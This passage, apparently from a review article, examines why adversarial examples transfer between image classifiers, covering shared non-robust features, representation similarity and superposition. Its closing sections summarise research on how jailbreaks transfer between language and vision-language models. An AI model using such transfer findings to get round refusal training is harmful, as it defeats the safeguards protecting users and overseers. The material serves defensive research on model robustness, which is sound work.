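The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fooling rate is the sum of the same-mistake and different-mistake rates. If every receiving model's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, same mistakes would make up a ninth of them and the correlation would be perfect. The size of that share is better evidence. In a targeted CIFAR-10 attack from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, VGG-16 made 426 same mistakes and 250 different ones, so 63% of its errors matched the source model's. An even spread would give 11%, and damage alone is unlikely to explain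 the difference.

Targeted attacks caused far less agreement when Waseda and colleagues used a dataset with more classes, made up of photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. For targeted attacks from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, same mistakes made up 6.0% to 9.8% of errors, depending on the attack, compared with the 1% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes. Untargeted attacks produced many more same mistakes, and their different mistakes tended to be confusions with another aircraft from the same manufacturer, so similarity between classes probably explains part of the untargeted result.

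On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack caused different mistakes around 20% of the time even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights. Some of these differences may be weak evidence about features, because when an attack fails to produce the chosen class in the source model, that model's wrong answer may be partly accidental. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that one-step targeted attacks often fail in this way.

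On CIFAR-10, models made the same mistake more often as the perturbation budget grew, but the rate at which they made different mistakes stayed about constant or rose.

### Using the same features differently

Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes, and that models weight them differently. Suppose a perturbed picture of a cat contains one unit of dog evidence and one unit of frog evidence. Model A gives dog evidence a weight of 3 and frog evidence a weight of 2, while model B has these weights reversed. A then classifies the picture as a dog, and B classifies it as a frog. Doubling the perturbation doubles both kinds of evidence, so the models still make different mistakes.

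A proof about two linear models shows that models can use the same features and still respond differently to the same perturbation. Both models use the same d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Model A weights the features in proportion to 1, 2, …, d, and model B weights them in proportion to d, d − 1, …, 1. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.11, both models are right more than 99% of the time. Shifting only the first 500 features by 2η against the label leaves A right more than 90% of the time but makes B wrong more than 90% of the time.

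The proof shows that such a perturbation exists, but an ordinary L-infinity attack on B would not find it. With a budget of 2η, that attack would shift all 1,000 features and fool A as well. Because the proof uses only two classes, it concerns failed transfer rather than different mistakes, although Waseda and colleagues say that it extends to more classes.

B may also classify a cat as a frog when the perturbation contains no frog evidence. An attack on A could weaken the evidence for "cat" and add dog evidence that B hardly uses. B would then predict the class it had ranked second, in this case "frog". Ozbulak and colleagues' results suggest that this is common.

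### The two-class attack

To look for features of two classes in one image, Waseda and colleagues built an attack that sends two models to different wrong classes. It searches within the budget for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

L(F₁(x′), t₁) + L(F₂(x′), t₂)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two models, t₁ and t₂ are randomly chosen classes, and L is the loss. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the perturbed images made ResNet-18 and VGG-16 each predict the class chosen for it. For pairs with the same starting weights, the rate was 92.0% for two ResNet-18s and 99.2% for two VGG-16s. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 60.0% for a convolutional network and a fully connected network.

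This success alone does not show which features the models use. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) reports attacks on four classifiers with the same architecture and training data. For each of 25 images, the attacks could fool any chosen subset of the classifiers without fooling the others. The researchers suggested that the classifiers use very different features. But an attacker with access to every model's gradients needs only gradients that are not parallel to do this, as in Wang and colleagues' selective perturbations. *Multi-attacks* (2023) shows that a single perturbation can make a model assign many images to many chosen classes. Models trained on randomly permuted labels were more susceptible to such attacks, although those labels leave no predictive features to learn.

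Retraining is more informative. Waseda and colleagues made two relabelled datasets from the same perturbed images, one with the classes aimed at the first model and the other with those aimed at the second. They trained new networks on each and tested them on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Models attacked together | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
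| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes aimed at ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes aimed at VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes aimed at the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes aimed at the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | Classes aimed at the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Classes aimed at the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

Most of these accuracies are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the images usually contained useful evidence for both chosen classes. Some of that evidence may be robust, because the labels were random and Goh found that random labels let robust features leak in.

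Waseda and colleagues say that every accuracy in their main results was above 10%. But the ResNet-18 trained on the classes that the attack aimed to make VGG-16 predict scored 10.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance, because guessing on 10,000 test images would vary by about 0.3 percentage points either way. A VGG-16 trained on the same labels scored 71.0%, so the images contained a lot of useful evidence that the ResNet-18 did not pick up. If a ResNet-18 cannot learn the features that VGG-16 uses, then it lacks them altogether, rather than sharing them and weighting them differently.

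Other results in the table also cast doubt on that conclusion. A ResNet-18 scored 63.5% when trained on the target classes for one VGG-16, but only 11.0% when trained on those for another VGG-16 with the same starting weights. On STL-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the target classes for a VGG-16 scored 53.7%. The two low scores may therefore be failures of training, even though Waseda and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and data augmentation for each CIFAR-10 run. Repeating each run with several sets of starting weights would show whether the low scores persist.

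### What the explanation would rule out

Shared non-robust features can explain why two models make the same mistake on an adversarial example, but they can also explain different mistakes if the models weight those features differently. The explanation therefore fits either outcome, just as it fits any transfer rate, unless someone measures the weights beforehand.

The shared-features explanation makes a testable claim about what the perturbation contains. The retraining results do not settle that claim for ordinary attacks, because Waseda and colleagues deliberately put evidence for two classes into each image. A closer test would use images that lead two models to different mistakes without being designed to do so. An experimenter would attack one model, keep the images that a second model misclassifies as a different wrong class, label them with the second model's prediction, and train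 a new network on them. A control network would train on the same images and labels without the perturbations. If the new network classified ordinary images no more accurately than the control, the second model's mistakes probably arose because the perturbation damaged evidence for the correct class and left that model's own runner-up class as its prediction.

Retraining can produce a negative result, as it did when Crawford and colleagues used perturbations designed not to transfer, so a score near chance here would count against the explanation. The 10.2% cell is such a score, but Waseda and colleagues do not treat it as evidence against the explanation.

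### Attacking two source models together

If models make different mistakes because they weight features differently, perturbations limited to features that several models use should cause fewer differing mistakes. Waseda and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the attacks either on ResNet-18 alone or on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, then applied them to VGG-16, using the same target classes in both cases.

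| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 right | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| VGG-16 makes a different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| VGG-16 makes the same mistake | 426 | 842 |

With the combined attack, the networks made the same mistake nearly twice as often, although the attack failed on ResNet-18 almost five times as often. Waseda and colleagues infer that the combined attack drops features specific to ResNet-18 and keeps those the networks share.

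The fall in different mistakes is less clear. By the paper's definition, the rate should be calculated only over images that fooled the source model, ResNet-18, and the number of these fell from 4,586 to 3,012. On that basis, the different-mistake rate rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, while the same-mistake rate rose from 9.3% to 28.0%. Different mistakes fell from 37% to 20% of VGG-16's errors. So adding DenseNet-121 mostly made VGG-16 predict the attacker's chosen class more often, and did little to prevent other errors. The images that still fooled ResNet-18 may also have been easier to attack, which would raise both rates.

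### Transfer class by class

Models can share features and still assign different labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes attacks between models trained on different lists of classes. To make the target model predict "snake", the attacker perturbs an image towards a related class that the source model was trained on, such as "lizard". This worked on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. Perturbing images towards "insect" to get "beetle" worked on 51% of terrier images and 16% of fungus images. The success rate therefore also depends on the original image. Counting only identical labels would miss some of the features that models share.

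More recent results vary by target class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), perturbations computed with CLIP made five convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 classify images as "tiger" 80.5% to 91.5% of the time, but as "road" only 14.6% to 26.5%. General fragility cannot explain this difference, because it occurred within the same networks. The researchers suggest that some classes depend on robust features, such as colours, that a perturbation can't easily imitate.

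That explanation is incomplete, because two transformers, ViT and Swin, predicted "road" 93.1% and 87.1% of the time. If the convolutional networks use robust features to recognise roads, the transformers must recognise them in some other way. Two models may therefore share non-robust features for one class but not for another, and an average transfer rate hides this. The cause may be training rather than architecture, because the convolutional networks came from one public collection and the transformers did not.

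## Comparing features inside networks

Researchers can compare two networks by showing both the same ordinary images and recording each network's activations. This involves no attack, so it could provide evidence of shared features that doesn't depend on transfer. But common measures of internal similarity can give high scores to networks that use different features.

### What similarity measures can miss

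The most widely used measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A and B be tables of the values in one layer of each network, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when units in one network rise and fall with units in the other from image to image.

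Two units can be highly correlated without responding to the same thing. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines one network with a unit that detects cats' ears and another with a unit that detects cats' tails. Most pictures that contain one also contain the other. If these were the only units in their layers and had a correlation of 0.9, CKA would be 0.81, but altering the ears would not affect the second network.

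*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) points out that popular similarity measures often give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### How similar are different architectures?

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) addressed the ears-and-tails problem by using rebuilt images, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. If a network that recognises cats by their tails is used to rebuild a picture of a toucan to match a cat, the result would be a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that looks for ears would not respond to the tail. Computing CKA on such images therefore gives a better idea of whether two networks use the same features.

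They compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary images, CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs of architectures. It was much lower on rebuilt images, so much of the apparent similarity came from features that occur together in photographs. As adversarial training made one architecture more robust, that architecture became more similar to every other, whether or not the other was robust. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed essentially the same measure and found that adversarial training also made ResNets and VGGs more alike on CIFAR-10.

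*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) supports only part of this. It compared networks using four similarity measures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets for rebuilt images, but for ordinary images it rose clearly only on full ImageNet. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to the final layer, because robust networks agreed more often when that layer was replaced with a newly trained one. Internal similarity is a poor guide to whether two networks will make the same prediction, because three of the four measures gave higher similarity for images on which two robust networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

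Comparing networks on rebuilt images is also close to testing transfer, which internal comparison was meant to avoid. An image rebuilt from a standard network looks almost exactly like the picture it started from, so it is much like an adversarial example aimed at the network's internal values. Checking how a second network responds to it resembles the attack on the penultimate layer that Springer and colleagues used. Low similarity between standard networks on rebuilt images therefore partly means that this kind of perturbation transfers poorly. Comparing networks on ordinary images avoids this overlap, but it can't show whether two networks detect the same feature or different features that appear together, such as ears and tails.

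### Why dissimilar models still fool each other

Adversarial examples can transfer often between standard networks even if those networks share little. A perturbation only has to change the receiving model's answer, and it can do that through a small part of what the model has learned.

In the earlier example, two models share 100 of their 400 coordinates, and the CKA between their inputs is only about 0.28. A large enough shift in the source model's coordinates still reduces the receiving model's accuracy to chance, while a smaller shift does much less damage at the same CKA, so similarity alone doesn't determine the transfer rate.

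Strongly robust networks resemble each other more than standard ones do, but small perturbations seldom fool them, so there are few adversarial examples to transfer. The shared-feature account depends on how far two networks share non-robust features, and a similarity score for a whole layer mixes these with everything else. The findings of Jones and colleagues count against the idea that all standard networks learn nearly the same features, but not against the partial overlap that transfer requires.

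### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition offers a different reason for networks to share weaknesses. With more features than dimensions, a network can't give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer holds the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. When each direction has length 1, reading off feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum over other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

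where h is the layer's vector of values. The first term is the feature itself, and the rest is interference from other features.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with "cat" in the direction (1, 0), "dog" in the direction (0, 1) and "grass" in the direction (0.71, −0.71). These directions are adapted from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). The network answers "cat" or "dog" according to which reading is higher. A picture contains 1 unit of dog evidence, 0.5 of cat evidence and no grass, so the network answers "dog". If an attacker adds 0.4 units of grass and changes nothing else, the cat reading rises to about 0.78 and the dog reading falls to about 0.72, so the network answers "cat". A second network stores cat and dog in the same way but grass in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The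 same change raises both of its readings by about 0.28, so it still answers "dog".

| Network | Cat reading after attack | Dog reading after attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass at (0.71, −0.71) | 0.78 | 0.72 | Cat |
| Grass at (0.71, 0.71) | 0.78 | 1.28 | Dog |

Adding grass raises the cat reading and lowers the dog reading in the first network, but it raises both equally in the second, so the attack fails there. The networks store the same three features and differ only in how they arrange them. Grass need not predict cats in either network's training data.

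Such interference does little harm on ordinary images as long as few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features together, in combinations that are rare in photographs, so that their small effects add up.

### Does superposition make networks vulnerable?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they represented more features per dimension. They noted that superposition could arguably also predict transfer, but hesitated to say how much it matters in practice.

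Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity (how often each feature is zero), since networks pack in more features when few are active at a time. More superposition generally made the reconstruction easier to disrupt, except when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

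Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether changing robustness changes superposition, using ResNet18s trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets from 0 to 5. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a layer can also be easier to rebuild because its values vary in fewer directions, whether or not its features interfere.

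Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 with a multi-step attack, but only to 128 with a one-step attack. Interference would produce a large rise like the first. But an autoencoder might need more features to describe any unusual image, so a comparison with random noise of the same size would help show whether the rise is specific to attacks.

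These experiments concern vulnerability and don't measure transfer. It is also unclear how much they conflict with the shared-feature account. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network discards its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. If that is right, the effect of adversarial training is evidence for both accounts.

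Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 units, and multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest sparsity levels, a network given ordinary training kept all 100 features.

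This result was almost inevitable. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attack had a tenth of the average input's L2 norm, or about 0.9 or more, so it could be several times larger than any weak feature. Reconstructing a weak feature also reduces the loss very little, because the loss uses squared errors and the weak features are 30 times smaller than the strong ones. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, which is not quite what Ilyas and colleagues meant. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and leaves real networks to later work.

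### How similar data could produce transfer

Stevinson and colleagues address transfer directly. In their main artificial task, each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer, which is recalculated from the perturbed input.

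They proved that the most efficient way to move a linear network of this kind from class j towards class k is to change each input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i and wₖ is the direction in which it reads class k. The attack therefore alters evidence for unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap with the difference between j and k. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

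The formula also explains when a perturbation should transfer. The formula depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so two networks have the same best attack if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation.

Networks tend to keep apart features that are often active together, because those would interfere most, so the data influence the arrangement. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights on each of three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent; in the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together; and in the third, the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to appear together. The similarity scores below measure how well the angles between classes match from one network to another, for six classes stored in two dimensions.

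| Training data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks trained on data with the same correlations can develop the same interference, and therefore the same weaknesses. In the grass example, two networks might both represent grass in a way that favours "cat" over "dog" because their training data contain the same combinations of objects. Adding grass would then fool both, even if grass does not predict cats. The shared cause would be the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, but the perturbation would not need to reverse a predictive pattern that both networks use.

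The experiment doesn't fully establish that last step. In the circular data, evidence for one class also makes neighbouring classes more likely, and the networks with the highest transfer rate may have been responding partly to this. Training a new network on the perturbations would help show how much predictive information they contain.

The result for independent data is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the shared-feature account. All the networks in the main experiments were more than 95% accurate and had to use the same class evidence, but only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on independent inputs. Sharing features is therefore not enough for transfer if the networks arrange them differently. Waseda and colleagues similarly proposed that models use the same features with different weights, but here the differences arise from a lack of space.

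### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers on four image datasets and placed a narrow layer before the final classification. For each attack, they used the final layer's weights to predict which other classes the perturbation would promote or suppress. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also suppressed "horse" and promoted "ship". On CIFAR-10, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

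The high correlation came from a transformer with an unusually narrow layer, which had only two dimensions for ten classes. It classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% when the layer had ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between classes in the final layer therefore seems to explain little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. It may matter more on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes. Features in earlier layers may also interfere.

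Networks with different starting weights developed similar patterns of interference between classes, which could help attacks transfer. The patterns followed visual resemblance, with classes such as "cat" and "dog" closer together. Networks that share predictive features of cats and dogs should show the same pattern, so this finding fits both interference and shared features as explanations of transfer. The transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the artificial task.

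### Changing the input or the representation

Two networks can compute the same answers from very different internal values. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to explain why some perturbations transfer and others do not. A data-space perturbation changes the input, which every model receives in the same form, whereas a representation-space perturbation directly changes the values inside one model.

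In one thought experiment, two networks always give the same output, but the second's internal values are a rotated copy of the first's. A change to the input affects both outputs identically, but the same change added to each network's internal values has different effects because its direction represents something different in each network. If the rotation is random and the layer has H values, the effect in the second network averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√H of the effect in the first. For a layer of 512 values, that is about 4%.

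Their experiments, on ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds but otherwise identical, broadly agreed. Perturbations of the images transferred with little or no loss of success, while perturbations of internal values mostly failed on the other networks, apart from occasional successes in the earliest layer tested. The networks may store the same features in different directions, which would not affect transfer through the image, so this failure is not evidence that they learned different features.

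Language models gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a model to produce material it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks that supplied internal values directly rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between versions of one Llama model that had received different further training. The cosine similarity between internal values was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. CKA separated the two groups less well because it ignores rotation. It was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs.

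### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, appear to be an exception to the rule that adversarial inputs transfer. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found little or no transfer of image jailbreaks between such models. In their own tests on 16 models, text jailbreaks did transfer, though success rates on the target models ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

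They explain the contrast by how these models handle pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a component called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. To the language model, a picture is therefore more like a direct change to its internal values than like a piece of text. No two models they compared represented the same images similarly after the projector. When they perturbed the projector's output instead of the picture, the perturbations did transfer, which suggests that the projectors had prevented transfer.

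The explanation doesn't fit their own distinction well. All these models receive a picture in the same form, so perturbing its pixels is a data-space attack. By their theorem, the attack should transfer between models that respond to pictures in the same way, however differently they store them. Since it doesn't transfer, the complete models must respond differently to the perturbed pictures. They might use different fragile image features, as the shared-feature account would suggest, or their projectors might treat the same features differently. A jailbreak also requires much more than a classification error, because the model has to produce a particular sort of answer. The models could therefore share some visual weaknesses even though the jailbreaks don't transfer.

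### Where the two accounts differ

Superposition can also explain the results from the relabelled datasets, in which a new network learns to classify ordinary images from another network's perturbations. Attacks that exploit interference usually change real evidence too. In the first network of the grass example, the most efficient attack changes cat, dog and grass evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so half of the perturbation's squared size goes into real evidence about cats and dogs, which a new network could learn from. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful parts of the network.

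The superposition and shared-feature accounts make different predictions about perturbations that contain no evidence of a class. If an experimenter perturbed only features like grass, which interfere with a class without predicting it, the superposition account predicts that the perturbations would transfer to any network with a similar arrangement of features. It also predicts that a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn nothing useful about ordinary ones. The shared-feature account predicts that the perturbations would not transfer.

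If adversarial examples transfer because of superposition, giving networks more dimensions for the same features should make them harder to fool and reduce transfer. If the cause is shared non-robust features, the extra dimensions should make little difference as long as those features still predict the label and training still rewards their use. Comparing small and large models would not settle which explanation is right, because larger models also tend to learn more features.

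None of these studies ran either test on a large model. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network. In their language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues compared overall geometry without identifying which features interfere or predict the label. Stevinson and colleagues expect their mechanism to remain relevant in larger models because these also seem to store more features than they have dimensions. They leave open whether the mechanism governs adversarial perturbations in those models.
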